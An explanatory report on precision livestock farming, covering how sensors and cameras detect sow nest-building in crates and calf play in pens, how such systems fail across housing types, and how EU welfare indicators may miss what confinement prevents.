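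A farrowing crate is a metal frame in which a sow can stand up and lie down but not turn round. The pig industry introduced it in the 1960s to stop sows from lying on their piglets. *Review of Temporary Crating of Farrowing and Lactating Sows* (Goumon, Illmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the crate's typical size as about 1.2 square metres, inside a pen of 3.6 to 4.6 square metres. Farmers usually move the sow into the crate several days before she is due and keep her there until they wean the piglets, about four weeks after birth.

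A sow with enough space and material spends much of her last day of pregnancy building a nest. *Prepartum Maternal Behavior of Domesticated Cattle*, which uses pigs as a comparison, reports that feral sows walk kilometres to find a good site. A loose sow in a pen gathers material, carries it to one spot, turns around, and paws and roots at it for hours. Building starts about 24 hours before the first piglet is born and peaks 4 to 12 hours before the birth, according to *Sow behaviour, parturition process and management in free farrowing systems* (Grahofer, 2026). Hormonal changes trigger nest building, which stops as oxytocin rises and the piled-up material makes the sow's udder more comfortable.

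Crated sows go through many of the same motions as loose sows. The European Food Safety Authority's *Welfare of pigs on farm* (2022) cites Damm and colleagues' finding that crated sows rub their noses on the floor and paw at it even with no material and no room to turn. They do this less than loose sows, with less variety and more interruptions. This is redirected behaviour, a motivated behaviour that an animal performs on a substitute, or on nothing, because its normal object is missing.

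### Predicting birth from movement

Pregnancy in sows lasts about 114 days but can vary from 105 to 125, so farmers can't tell from the calendar exactly when a sow will give birth. A few hours' warning would let farmers attend difficult births and heat the area where the piglets will lie. Gómez and colleagues found 83 products for pig farming on sale in 2020, of which only four were activity accelerometers and eight were cameras for monitoring behaviour. Most of the published evidence on predicting birth comes from research systems.

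Traulsen, Scheel and colleagues (2018), in *Using Acceleration Data to Automatically Detect the Onset of Farrowing in Sows*, fitted ear tags to crated sows on a German research farm. Their software used a cumulative sum, which adds up deviations from the sow's own baseline until they pass a limit:

C now = max(0, C before + X − (μ + k))

X is an index of how much the sow's movement has risen since the same time the day before. μ is her average X four or five days before her due date, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose μ is 10, k is 5 and the limit is 15. If X is 12, 18, 22 and 25 in four successive hours, C is 0, 3, 10 and 20, so the alarm goes off in the fourth hour, when C passes the limit.

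The choice of k determines which mistakes the system makes. With a low k, every sow triggered an alarm before farrowing, but only about a tenth of the alarms came in the last 12 hours. All the alarms came in the last 12 hours when k was very high, but more than half of the sows triggered none. The best setting gave an alarm in the last 12 hours for 84% of sows. The researchers chose it by trying many settings on the same sows, so it would probably do worse on others.

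A camera system from southern China estimates the number of minutes until a sow gives birth. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Sow Farrowing Onset Time Using Activity Time Series*, filmed 20 crated sows, all pregnant for the first time, and measured their movement with optical flow, the method that OpticFlock uses on broilers. They trained a neural network on 16 of the sows and tested it on the other four. Its estimates in the last 18 hours before birth were wrong by 5.4 minutes on average, while two simpler networks were wrong by more than an hour on the same sows. The result needs repeating elsewhere before a farmer relies on it, because the gap is so large and the test used only four sows from the same farm.

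Researchers in Vienna studied sows in pens with a straw rack and a crate that stayed open until after birth. *Dynamics of Sows' Activity Housed in Farrowing Pens* (Oczak, Maschat and Baumgartner, 2019) used ear tags to generate two alarms, one when activity rose and another when it fell again. *Implementation of Computer-Vision-Based Farrowing Prediction in Pens with Temporary Sow Confinement* (Oczak, Maschat and Baumgartner, 2023) describes how the researchers later replaced the tags with cameras.

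| System | Sows tested | Housing | Nesting material | Warning of birth | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues, ear tag | About 20 | Crate | None mentioned | In the last 12 hours for 84% | No alarm in the last 12 hours for 16% |
| Liu and colleagues, camera | 4 | Crate | None mentioned | Continuous estimate | 5.4 minutes on average in the last 18 hours |
| Oczak and colleagues, ear tag | 26 | Pen with open crate | Straw | Median of about 9 hours | No alarm for 8 sows |
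| Oczak and colleagues, camera | 44 | Pen with open crate | Straw | Median of about 13 hours | No alarm for 13 sows |

In the last study, the number of sows without an alarm rose from 13 to 20 when the researchers used a detector not trained on that type of pen. The detector sometimes mistook parts of the pen for a sow, which added false movement and hid the real rise in movement. Housing can therefore affect even a task as simple as finding a sow in a small pen.

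### One signal, two descriptions

Traulsen and colleagues attribute the rise in activity mainly to nest-building, and Liu and colleagues list nesting among its likely causes. But the farmer would learn from their systems only that a birth is approaching. The Vienna team describes the same rise as the start of nest-building and the later fall as its end.

The Vienna software detected changes in the sows' activity, which the researchers interpreted as nest-building. In their videos they marked only the births of the first and last piglets, not nest-building itself, but the interpretation is sensible because the timing fits and the sows had straw.

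The Vienna description is also more useful where the farmer can act on it. If a sow has started to build a nest, someone can fill her straw rack. In a crate over a slurry pit, loose straw may block the drains, so the same message would describe a problem that the farmer can't easily solve. Tuyttens and colleagues observed that farmers have little reason to buy alarms for such problems.

A sow's activity rises before she gives birth, whether she is in a crate or an open pen. A high reading from an ear tag therefore doesn't show whether she is arranging straw or pawing at concrete.

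### What a sensor records when a behaviour is blocked

Confinement can change what a sow does, make her inactive, or remove a behaviour so completely that nothing in her data points to it.

**Redirected behaviour and stereotypies.** An ear tag records a crated sow's pawing and rooting as extra movement, and the farmer correctly concludes that she will soon give birth. More detailed measurements might also show that something is wrong. Goumon and colleagues describe a study in which sows confined two days before their due date performed nest-building behaviour 32% more often than loose sows, but in bouts that were 36% shorter. Software that recognised pawing and rooting and timed each bout could look for this pattern. Posture changes seem to be a less reliable measure, since confinement increased them in one large study but had no effect on them in another.

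Stereotypies are repetitive movements with no obvious function, such as biting the bars or chewing with an empty mouth. They are good targets for a camera because they look much the same each time. A farmer alerted to bar biting might reasonably suspect the crate, but a count of stereotypies could miss a real improvement in housing. In three studies that Goumon and colleagues reviewed, opening the crate several days after birth did not reduce stereotypies over the following days, although the sows explored more and interacted more with their piglets. The habit may outlast its cause, or the researchers may have stopped watching too soon.

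**Inactivity.** When a sow lies still, a tag records little movement, and the farmer will probably conclude, often correctly, that she is resting. Under semi-natural conditions, sows stay mostly inactive in the nest for the first two days after giving birth, and sows in crates and loose pens are also mostly inactive then. But a sow may also lie still because she is ill, or has become apathetic and unresponsive to her surroundings. Before giving birth, she may lie still because the crate leaves her little else to do, which *Welfare of pigs on farm* calls "enforced inactivity".

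Other data could help to separate these explanations, which the activity reading alone can't do. A fever or a drop in feed intake would suggest illness. To tell rest from apathy, someone could offer the sow straw at a time when she is normally awake and see whether she takes an interest. Some sensors also don't measure posture fully. Knoll, Gygax and Hillmann (2024), in *Sow serenity*, found that their leg sensor measured total lying time well but could not distinguish a lying sow from a sitting one, because her hind leg is in much the same position in both postures.

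A crated sow can't walk off to look for a nest site before giving birth, so a step counter records almost nothing. A farmer who sees only crated sows has no reason to think that anything is missing. The sow's pawing is a clue that she might use straw, but nothing in the record shows that she would search for a nest site.

In natural surroundings, a sow leaves the nest with her piglets a week or two after giving birth and rejoins her group. Knoll and colleagues put the same leg sensors on 12 sows in crates and 12 in free pens on a commercial German farm, and left the sensors on almost until weaning. From about day 15, the free sows lay down and got up more often, reaching about eight bouts of lying per six hours by day 20. As weaning approached, the free sows spent less time lying, while the crated sows spent more.

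The researchers suggest only that this activity may reflect the urge to leave the nest, because the free sows had nowhere to lead their piglets. Still, the activity was absent from the crated sows' records, and the researchers could tell only because they had also tracked free sows. Any rule for flagging missing behaviour would need a similar comparison.

A free sow can look abnormal when judged by norms from crated sows. Grahofer describes an experiment in which the first ten piglets took 114 minutes to arrive in crates but 170 to 180 minutes in pens, where the sows stood and moved about more. He warns that limits on birth times developed in crates could lead people to classify a normal birth in a pen as difficult and intervene unnecessarily. Other studies he cites found faster births in pens, so the correct limit for pens is uncertain, but developers should not simply copy the one from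 crates.

### Does a crated sow want a nest?

An activity curve alone isn't enough to infer that a sow wants something she can't have. She might be restless because she is in pain, since contractions become more frequent about six hours before the first piglet is born. But activity often rises well before that, and pain doesn't explain very well why crated sows make the same nose and foot movements that loose sows use to build nests.

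Hormones might also produce the movements automatically, without the sow wanting anything. Loose sows keep building even when given a ready-made nest, which offers some support for this. But it could equally mean that sows want to build, in which case a comfortable mat in the crate would not satisfy them.

Researchers can separate these possibilities by making a sow work for straw, as von Keyserlingk and colleagues made cows push a gate to reach pasture. If nest-building were purely automatic, she would have no reason to work for material. *Welfare of pigs on farm* describes sows as highly motivated to get nesting material on the day before farrowing, which counts against the automatic explanation. It would still be useful to know how hard sows will work for straw compared with food, and whether they will also work for room to turn round.

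Evidence from stress hormones is more mixed. Several studies in Goumon and colleagues' review found higher cortisol before birth in sows that could not build nests, especially those having their first litter. But when other researchers confined sows in pens where they already lived and had straw, cortisol did not rise, and it was higher in sows that stayed loose. Cortisol also rises before birth in any housing, according to *Are Larger Litters a Concern for Piglet Survival*. *Synthetic Olfactory Agonist Use in the Farrowing House to Reduce Sow Distress* explains that part of this rise signals the start of labour and helps the fetuses develop. A single high reading therefore shows very little, and only a comparison between similar sows at the same stage is informative.

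Oxytocin, which drives contractions, may respond to nesting materials as well as to space. In an experiment that Grahofer cites, it averaged 14.3 picograms per millilitre in sows in pens with straw, sawdust, newspaper, branches and rope, 11.2 in sows in crates, and 11.1 in sows in pens with only a bucket of sawdust. A larger pen with little nesting material therefore made no difference. Goumon and colleagues report that confinement seems to affect cortisol more than the lack of material does, possibly because confined sows can't walk.

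Difficulty building a nest may also prolong the birth. *Defining "Normal" in Pig Parturition* cites a study by Oliviero and colleagues in which births took about an hour and a half longer in sows that couldn't nest than in loose sows with nesting material. Several studies of confinement before birth have found no such difference.

There is good evidence that many crated sows want to build nests, but it comes mainly from the form of their movements and their motivation to get material. The sensor adds only the timing. Researchers could recognise what a crated sow was doing with her nose and feet because they had watched loose sows build nests.

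### The case for crates

A sow that lies down carelessly can crush and kill several newborn piglets. Crates reduce these deaths. Goumon and colleagues report that, in studies of sows with litters of more than 16 piglets, leaving sows loose more than doubled early piglet deaths on average compared with confining them before birth. Where researchers recorded the causes, deaths from crushing increased the most.

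On the farm that Knoll and colleagues studied, 17% of live-born piglets died in the crate system and 41% in the free pens. Both systems had about 17 live-born piglets per litter, so roughly three per litter died in the crates and seven in the free pens. Reported mortality in established free systems is much lower than 41%. The farm had adapted pens sold for weaned pigs, the staff had no experience with loose sows, and the sows often lay in the dunging area, apparently because the barn was too hot. Piglet mortality can therefore be this high when a farm removes the crate and changes little else.

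Results from Switzerland, which has banned farrowing crates, are more encouraging. An analysis of more than 330,000 litters on 255 farms found no significant difference in piglet mortality between 2003, when farmers were still switching from crates, and 2017, although litters had grown. Sweden also bans crates, but its piglet mortality has risen over the past decade and is high for its litter size. Good pens, suitable breeds and experienced staff can apparently replace much of the protection a crate provides, but a ban doesn't ensure that farms have them.

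Defenders of crates can also point out that welfare includes the piglets, which presumably want to avoid being crushed. Showing that a sow wants to build a nest gives farmers a reason to look for a way to protect the piglets while still letting her build one, but it doesn't settle how to weigh that want against several piglets' lives.

### Closing the crate after nest-building

One compromise is temporary crating, in which the sow stays loose while she builds her nest and the farmer confines her only for the days when piglets are most at risk. From 2033, Austria will limit crating to this period, up to four days after birth. From 2036, Germany will allow at most five days. The European Commission has postponed its plans for pigs.

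The Vienna team's two alarms are meant for this system. The farmer adds straw after the first and closes the crate after the second, which came a median of about two hours before birth in the ear-tag study. But of the 18 second alarms in the validation group, five came after the first piglet had been born. If the farmer waits for such a late alarm, the crate can't protect the earliest piglets, and moving a sow into position once labour has started may add to her stress. Closing the crate earlier interrupts sows that are still building nests.

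It is also unclear whether confining the sow only after birth protects piglets as well as confining her beforehand. Goumon and colleagues found two studies in which early mortality was similarly low with either timing, and two in which confinement after birth was little better than no confinement. Reopening the crate within three to five days seems to increase piglet deaths.

Nearly half of the second alarms in the ear-tag study came between six in the evening and six in the morning, when most farms have no staff in the barn. Oczak and colleagues suspect that most farmers would therefore close the crate for the night at the first alarm. If so, farmers would confine many sows just as the sows were starting to build a nest, even though the alarm was designed to give them time to build one.

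## Calf play measured across different space allowances

Researchers could tell which activity the farrowing crate prevented by comparing crated sows with free sows wearing the same sensors. In *From Manual Observation to Automated Monitoring*, Yang, Lesscher and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of comparison from two types of housing to a range of pen sizes for dairy calves. They measured how much the calves played in each, then trained software to recognise play on video.

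Play is useful to measure because it may indicate a positive state, which few farm sensors can detect. Calves play less when they are ill, hungry or afraid.

### Ten minutes a day

The researchers filmed 64 calves (60 according to the abstract) on 14 commercial Dutch farms. They lived in groups of two to six in straw-bedded pens with 2.7 to 18 square metres per calf. Seven trained observers went through 17 hours of video from each farm and timed every bout of play, such as galloping, pushing another calf head to head, butting a fixture or tossing straw.

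The average calf played for 1.0% of the time, or about ten minutes a day. Individual calves ranged from 49 seconds to 32 minutes. Social play made up 55% of the total, and running, jumping and kicking made up about a quarter.

More space did not steadily bring more play:

| Space per calf | Calves | Share of time playing | Minutes in 17 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–8 m² | 9 | 0.60% | 6 |
| 8–10 m² | 10 | 1.59% | 16 |
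| 10–12 m² | 11 | 1.35% | 14 |
| 12–14 m² | 8 | 0.40% | 4 |
| 16–18 m² | 7 | 1.29% | 13 |

Calves with less than 6 m² played more than those with 6 to 8 m². Space accounted for 21% of the variation in play, and its effect remained significant after the researchers allowed for age, health and group size. But they attributed 37% of the variation to differences between farms. The study averaged about three pens for each of its seven bands of space (20 pens in total), so one unusual farm could produce a peak or a dip in play.

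Yang and colleagues advise caution about the low figure at 12 to 14 m² for this reason. The peak at 8 to 10 m² deserves the same caution because it rests on only ten calves, yet they recommend that range as a target for farmers. They also acknowledge that farms with roomy pens may have more attentive staff or give calves more to play with, so the study can't show that space caused the difference.

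Calves with less than 4 m² spent 0.11% of their time running, jumping and kicking, while those with 10 to 12 m² spent 0.54%. Despite this difference, space did not significantly predict this kind of play, though it did predict social play. The study had so few calves that it could easily have missed a real effect of space on running.

### What a range of pens can reveal

Suppose that a developer wants to estimate how much play changes with each extra square metre. The simplest estimate is the slope of a straight line through the data:

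slope = sum of (s − average s) × (p − average p) / sum of (s − average s)²

Here s is a calf's space and p is her playing time. If every calf has 3 m², each s equals the average, so the slope's numerator and denominator are both zero. The slope is then undefined however many calves the developer films, just as the selection ratio for pasture is undefined in a closed barn.

A straight line would poorly describe the relationship between space and play in the Dutch calves, but fitting any other curve also requires data from calves with different space allowances. This variation also affects what a monitor can report. If every calf in a barn has 7 m² and plays for six minutes, no calf stands out, but the barn's play time looks low compared with the other Dutch farms.

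Yang and colleagues envisage a commercial system that would alert farmers when play drops below a threshold. They want to test it on 5 to 10 farms, then on 50 to 100, and use the larger group to build benchmarks. The benchmarks would help with the problem of a shared deficit, provided that the threshold is based on them and not on each farm's own history.

Every calf in the study had more space than the European Union's legal minimum of 1.5 to 1.8 m² per calf, and less than the 20 m² that the European Food Safety Authority recommends so that calves can run and jump fully. Yang and colleagues nevertheless call the minimum inadequate and suggest that 20 m² may be more than calves need. Older experiments that they cite support the first claim. Calves in those experiments played more with 4 to 5.4 m² than with 1.35 m², and more with 3 to 4 m² than with 1.5 to 2.2 m². The second claim depends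 on play levelling off above 10 m², and the evidence for that is weak because the largest space band had only seven calves.

Space was also the only housing feature the researchers deliberately varied. They chose farms with group pens and straw, so their data can't be used to estimate how much less a calf plays when she lives alone or on a bare floor. A calf alone would have no partner for head-to-head pushing, the most common social game. The study also didn't include calves living in a field with their mothers, who might play in ways or amounts that couldn't be predicted from calves in pens.

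Nor does the amount of play show how much a calf wants more space. Researchers would need a preference test for that.

### A classifier with 97.6% accuracy

The software uses one model to find each calf in a video frame, a second to follow her outline from frame to frame, and a third to turn the cropped image into a list of 1,024 numbers. A small neural network then uses these numbers to classify the frame as active playing, non-active playing or not playing. The researchers trained this network on frames from 108 hours of video from six of the farms.

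The system classified 97.6% of the test frames correctly and recognised 99.4% of those that showed active play. But the test frames came from the same six farms as the training frames. Yang and colleagues say that its performance on the other eight farms, or on any new farm, is unknown.

They also don't mention keeping all of a calf's frames on one side of the split between training and test data, so the test may have been easier than it sounds, as with the pig calls. (The published numbers don't quite add up either. The 15,979 training frames and 7,609 test frames come to more than the 22,827 in the whole data set, so either one number is wrong or some frames were in both.)

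A third of the test frames showed active play, whereas calves play for about 1% of the day. The network mislabelled 0.8% of the "not playing" frames as active play. Even if all play were active, only 100 of 10,000 frames from an ordinary day in a barn would show it, and the network would detect 99 of them. It would also label about 79 of the other 9,900 frames as active play, so 44% of its detections would be wrong.

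These errors would hide much of the effect of space. If calves play for 0.4% of the time in one pen and 1.59% in another, the second group plays about four times as much. The software would report about 1.2% and 2.4%, only a twofold difference. A developer could subtract the false reports, but would need to know that the network makes them at the same rate in every pen.

The accuracy figure also leaves out calves that the earlier stages missed. On one farm, the tracker failed completely because of changing light and white calves on pale straw, and the researchers dropped that farm from the training data. In pens larger than 50 m², a calf more than ten metres from the camera could appear too small to analyse, so the system would lose some data where calves had the most room to run.

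### Learning the pen instead of the animal

A classifier can do well on familiar farms by using clues that have nothing to do with the animal. Tuyttens and colleagues retell the story of a student project to distinguish wolves from huskies in pictures. The program did very well on its training pictures by detecting snow, which was in nearly all the wolf pictures and few of the husky ones.

A program trained to detect calf play could easily learn to detect straw instead. Suppose that a developer collects 1,000 clips of calves playing and 1,000 of calves not playing. 900 of the playing clips come from pens with straw, and 900 of the others come from pens with bare concrete. A program that detects only straw would classify 90% of the clips correctly. A random split between training and test data wouldn't expose the problem, because the test clips would have the same mixture of floors.

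If the developer then installed the program in a barn where every pen has straw, it would record the calves as playing all day. If someone used it to compare barns, it would show more play in calves on straw than in calves on concrete. Calves on straw may in fact play more, but the program would produce that result even if they didn't.

So varied housing helps only if each kind of behaviour appears in each kind of housing. The developer above could film more play on concrete and more resting on straw. Testing on farms not used in training is also essential, preferably including some where the usual link between floor and behaviour is reversed.

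Yang and colleagues reduced the risk by cropping each calf along her outline, which removes most of the pen. This worked less well for white calves on white straw, where the outline sometimes spread into the bedding. Cropping also can't remove every trace of housing, such as the dirt on a calf in a small pen, who may be dirtier or closer to the camera.

### From pasture to barn

Sensors worn by an animal don't record the floor, but they can still fail when the animal moves to a different kind of housing. In *Training and Validating a Machine Learning Model for the Sensor-Based Monitoring*, Schmeling, Elmamooz and colleagues (2021) fitted collars to cows on three Bavarian farms, trained a model to recognise lying using 34.5 hours of data from pasture, and tested it on 480.5 hours from pasture and barns.

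The model was right 93.2% of the time on pasture and 81.4% of the time in the barn, so its error rate was nearly three times as high in the barn. Its most common error was to classify a cow as lying when she was standing still and chewing the cud. This would make her seem to rest more than she did. If she was standing because her cubicle was uncomfortable, the farmer would miss the problem.

Housing may not explain the whole drop. The researchers recorded one of the three farms in March, with its cows indoors throughout the trial, and the other two in summer and autumn, so differences between the farms and their cows could also have contributed. The model found 95.6% of separate lying bouts on pasture and 93.4% in the barn, so a developer could trust its bout count in the barn more than its total lying time.

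The performance loss here is from pasture to barn, which is less usual because most systems are first developed in barns. Schmeling and colleagues cite earlier work in which models performed poorly in whichever setting, barn or pasture, they were not trained in.

Whether a feeding monitor appears to work better indoors or outdoors can depend on which statistic a vendor quotes. In *Validation of automatic monitoring of feeding behaviours in sheep and goats*, the monitor's specificity for feeding was 0.25 higher in the barn than on pasture, so it less often recorded other behaviour as feeding. Yet its precision, the share of recorded feeding that was real, was 0.23 lower in the barn. This can happen if the animals spend less of the day feeding in the barn, because even a few false detections make up a large share of the records when real feeding is rare.

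Even a perfectly accurate sensor would need a different norm in each place. *Use of animal-mounted accelerometers to identify positive welfare in dairy cattle* compared readings from 107 cows while housed and at pasture. The cows lay down for 11.5 hours a day indoors and 10.2 hours outdoors. Outdoors, they took more steps and lay down less often, but for about as long each time. This differs from the earlier finding that cows lie longer on pasture than in cubicles, so neither pattern holds everywhere. A farmer who moved cows to pasture but kept the barn's norm for lying time could get a warning that they were resting too little, when they might just be grazing.

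Training on both indoor and outdoor pictures helps with at least the simplest task, finding the cows. *AI-Powered Cow Detection in Complex Farm Environments* (2025) trained one model on pictures from three indoor and three outdoor cameras. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, reached about 90% in both settings. However, the test covered the same six types of camera, and recognising what a cow is doing in an unfamiliar barn is considerably harder.

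### What the training data cover

The share of available training images that comes from indoor housing can't be calculated reliably, even for cattle. *Public Computer Vision Datasets for Precision Livestock Farming* (2024) surveyed 58 public collections of livestock images, almost half of them of cattle. It lists where researchers recorded 27 of the cattle collections. Many were recorded outdoors, but others are labeled only "farm", which could mean a barn or a field.

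The outdoor collections complicate the claim that farm data come mainly from confined animals. But public image collections are not a representative sample of the data companies use, and an outdoor picture may have been taken to identify a cow or count a herd, in which case it would add little to a model of behaviour. A better survey would record the type of floor, the space per animal, outdoor access and the behaviours people had labelled.

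Siegford, Steibel and colleagues (2023), in *The quest to develop automated systems for monitoring animal behavior*, write that developers often use small data sets with too little variety in animals, activities, camera angles and surroundings. They add that most developers have no training in animal behaviour, and recommend asking whether the people who train a system understand the behaviour it is supposed to detect. Someone who has watched calves play only in small pens might not think to include long gallops when training a system to detect play.

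In *A Computer Vision Pipeline for Individual-Level Behavior Analysis*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report software that recognised nine pig behaviours with 94.2% accuracy, but the videos showed a single pen of eight pigs. The pen had a partly slatted floor with some straw and shredded paper, so the result is little evidence of how well the software would work for pigs on bare slats or in a field.

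Developers have rarely checked how their systems perform elsewhere. Tuyttens and colleagues reported in 2022 that only 14% of commercial dairy systems had been externally validated, and that only 23% of publications on precision livestock farming for pigs described proper validation. They also noted that most of the dairy systems had been tested only on adult cows, not on calves like those in the Dutch pens.

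These percentages are dated, and newer ones are hard to find, but researchers still make the same complaint. Foris, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *AI for One Welfare*, write that systems often lack rigorous independent validation, particularly across different conditions. *Vision-based livestock pose estimation for precision livestock farming* (2026), a review of software that locates an animal's joints and other body parts, calls for more varied data from several sites and more explicit testing under working conditions.

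A higher validation rate would not necessarily solve the housing problem, because a company could test a system on ten new farms that all have the same cubicles, breed and feeding routine. Buyers need to know both whether the farms were new and which kinds of housing the test covered.

### General-purpose models

Developers can also start with a model trained on pictures from the internet instead of farms, as the calf study did for several stages. The model that turned pictures of each calf into numbers had been trained on 142 million images, which is probably one reason the researchers needed so few labelled frames of their own.

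The detector had learned from ordinary photographs, mostly taken at eye level. Even a very large collection of such images can lack the view that a barn camera provides. With cameras mounted on the side of the pen, the detector found between 75% and 100% of the calves in sampled frames, but with an overhead camera on one farm, it found one calf out of four.

Foris and colleagues tested whether a general-purpose model could score welfare with only written instructions and a few examples. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts text and images, to judge whether a cow's hind leg, hindquarter or udder was clean or dirty. The criteria came from the Welfare Quality protocol, a European scheme for assessing farms. For each body part, they showed the model two clean and two dirty examples, then eight test images, half of them dirty. The model judged each image ten times.

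The best results came when the researchers cut out the relevant body part and removed everything else:

| Body part | Accuracy | Dirty images correctly called dirty | Clean images wrongly called dirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hind leg | 71% | 100% | 58% |
| Hindquarter | 62% | 100% | 76% |
| Udder | 52% | 75% | 71% |

Half of the images were clean, so the last column follows from the other two. A program that always answered "dirty" would have been right half the time, and the model did hardly better than that on udders. Foris and colleagues suspect that it had trouble distinguishing body parts and may have classified brown coats as dirty. Removing only the background made little difference, so dirt in the barn was probably not the main cause of the errors.

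The test was very small, with eight images per body part, and newer models may do much better than GPT-4o. But cleanliness is one of the simplest things in the protocol to judge from a picture, so the result is a good reason to check a general-purpose model on real farm images before using it to judge anything harder.

Image generators show a different bias. Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk (2025), in *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI*, used DALL-E 3, the generator then built into ChatGPT, to make 100 pictures of dairy or pig farms for each of 48 prompts. The prompt "A dairy farm" produced cows on pasture every time, and "A pig farm" produced pigs outdoors 99% of the time. When they asked for the reality of most farms, 94% of the dairy pictures and 91% of the pig pictures still showed animals outdoors.

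This is the opposite of the bias in much farm monitoring, which covers barns but not fields. The cause was OpenAI's system, which automatically rewrote short prompts to add detail and tended to add green fields and blue skies. When the researchers blocked the rewriting, 60% of the basic dairy pictures and 96% of the basic pig pictures showed animals indoors. The generator could evidently draw a modern barn, so its training images can't have left barns out entirely.

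Blocking the rewriting did not make the pictures accurate for every country. For the United States, 4% of the basic dairy pictures showed pasture access, close to the real figure of under 3%. For New Zealand, only 29% of the pictures showed it, although 99% of dairy cows there have access to pasture. A single correction for "too much pasture" would therefore make the pictures more realistic for some countries and less realistic for others.

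Adding outdoor scenes from such a generator to a barn data set might make a detector more reliable at finding cows in fields. The pictures would not help estimate how much a cow wants to be in a field, because no cow in them chose to be there.

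## European welfare indicators and sensor data

The calf-play monitor's developers hope to use data from many farms to set a warning threshold. The European Commission faces a similar task on a larger scale, because it plans to include welfare indicators in the EU farm-animal laws it drafts. If those indicators measure only harm, a farm could pass without giving its animals straw, a nest or a field.

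### What is law and what is still a plan

The EU's old rules on hen cages still applied in early December 2026. G4Food's *Eliminarea cuștilor pentru găini* explains that they have banned conventional battery cages since 2012 but allow enriched cages, which must give each hen at least 750 square centimetres, a nest, litter and perches.

The plan to phase these out appears in the European Commission's *EU strategy on livestock* (2026), adopted on 7 July. The strategy states the Commission's intentions but creates no legal obligations, as Animal Law Europe's *What does the ‘Livestock’ Strategy really mean for animals?* points out. According to The Brussels Times, the Commission intends to propose new rules for laying hens and broilers by the end of 2026. The rules would phase out cages, introduce "practical on-farm welfare indicators", end the systematic killing of male chicks and set equivalent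 requirements for imports. A similar proposal for pigs, due by the second quarter of 2027, would cover the move from crates to pens. British Agriculture Bureau's *EU publishes livestock strategy* reports that the shift to non-confined housing is to happen "where feasible", which could allow many exceptions.

The strategy also calls for wider use of sensors, robotics, early-warning systems and precision livestock farming. The Commission is promoting this technology while planning to phase out some of the housing where it is used. A company that trained its software on caged hens would need new data to sell it to cage-free farms.

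Most of the detail on hens comes from a leaked draft, which the Commission could still change. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* reports that new or refurbished units would have to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect, while existing cage farms would have 12 years to convert. If it took effect in 2028, some hens could live in cages until 2040. Enriched cages held about 135 million hens in 2025, or 34.5% of the EU flock. The draft estimates that the changes would add about 0.3 euro cents to the cost of producing an egg, a third of which would come from ending the killing of male chicks. FarmingUK expects the formal proposal on 9 December 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it for it to become law.

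The Commission has missed such a date before. In June 2021, it responded to End the Cage Age, a petition with about 1.4 million signatures, by promising to propose a ban on cages by the end of 2023. It proposed nothing, and in February 2024 told the organisers that it still intended to act but gave no new date, according to Adnkronos' *Gabbie animali*. The organisers sued. At a hearing in March 2026, the Commission did not claim that more research was needed, but argued that its timetable had been indicative and not binding, as The Brussels Times' *Civil society against the Commission* reports.

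On 25 November 2026, the EU's General Court ruled against the Commission. dpa-AFX's *EU-Kommission wegen Untätigkeit bei Käfighaltung verurteilt* (2026) explains that as long as the Commission intends to follow up the petition, it must publish a timetable and replace it whenever it falls behind. The Commission can still appeal. The judges did not set a deadline, and the Commission could avoid further steps by formally withdrawing its promise, according to UA.News' *EU court finds Commission inactive on cage ban*. Compassion in World Farming, the charity that led the case, says the Commission has confirmed in a letter that it doesn't intend to withdraw the promise. The ruling matters most for calves, rabbits, ducks, geese and quail, which have no timetable.

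### Two kinds of indicator

Animal-based indicators are welfare measures taken on the animal, such as lameness or injury, while resource-based indicators are taken on its surroundings, such as space, litter or outdoor access. An inspector who finds no perches in a hen house knows that the hens can't perch, but not whether they are healthy. Checking the hens for injuries would give the inspector some information about their health, but a low injury rate doesn't show whether they have ever had a perch.

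The Commission has not published the indicators it wants for hens, and FarmingUK's account of the leak mentions none. The closest list is in the Commission's 2024 framework for evaluating welfare under the Common Agricultural Policy, the EU's system of farm subsidies. Pastorelli, Iacono and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating physiological indicators and Precision Livestock Farming to support European animal welfare*, compared this framework with 100 publications on farm sensors. They describe it as a set of 13 indicators, and the table below lists eight of them. The counts and most of the sensors come from their review, while the last column is an inference from what each indicator measures.

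| Indicator | Type | What can measure it | Publications | Would it register an option never provided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | Animal-based | Farm records; cameras and microphones for early warning | 5 | No |
| Morbidity (disease) | Animal-based | Cameras, temperature and activity sensors | 13 | No |
| Antimicrobial use | Management-based | Treatment and prescription records | 0 | No |
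| Lameness | Animal-based | Accelerometers, pressure sensors, cameras | 12 | No |
| Injuries | Animal-based | Cameras | 5 | Only if the lack leads to injuries |
| Abnormal behaviours | Animal-based | Cameras, microphones | No separate count | Only if the lack leads to abnormal behaviour |
| Stocking density | Resource-based | Cameras that count animals | 1 | Yes, but only space |
| Human–animal interaction | Animal-based | No established sensor | 0 | No |

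(A management-based indicator describes what the farmer does.)

Of the 100 publications across all 13 indicators, 76 dealt with animal-based indicators, 21 with resource-based ones and three with management-based ones. Twenty of the 21 resource-based publications were about heat stress, which researchers often measure with a thermal camera pointed at the animal, so 21 is an overestimate of the interest in housing. The other one was about space and used images to count pigs. The three management-based publications were about whether animals lived alone or in groups.

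The way the reviewers chose publications probably exaggerates the imbalance. They looked for non-invasive measurements of the body, such as temperature and heart rate, and excluded many papers that had none, so a paper on a sensor for wet litter could easily have been left out. Research is also scarce because inspectors don't need machine learning to see whether a shed has perches.

Better sensors would still have to measure the right thing. G4Food gives the limit for a barn system as nine hens per square metre. Free-range hens live under the same indoor conditions but also get at least four square metres each outdoors. A camera that measured indoor density could therefore record nine hens per square metre in both systems, even though only the free-range hens can go outside. The code stamped on the egg already distinguishes the two systems, with 1 for free range and 2 for barn.

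A missing option sometimes leads to visible injuries. Pigs without material to root in are more likely to bite each other's tails, so a camera that scores injuries may detect part of the problem. But tail wounds have several possible causes, and a farmer can improve the score by removing the biter without giving the other pigs anything to root in.

Stevenson's *Precision livestock farming* cites Danish data showing that conventional pig farms use far more antimicrobials than organic ones, even after large cuts. An indicator based on antimicrobial use would capture this difference without a sensor, but not its cause. Organic rules restrict these drugs, so low use could reflect the rules as well as healthier pigs.

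### Starting from the housing

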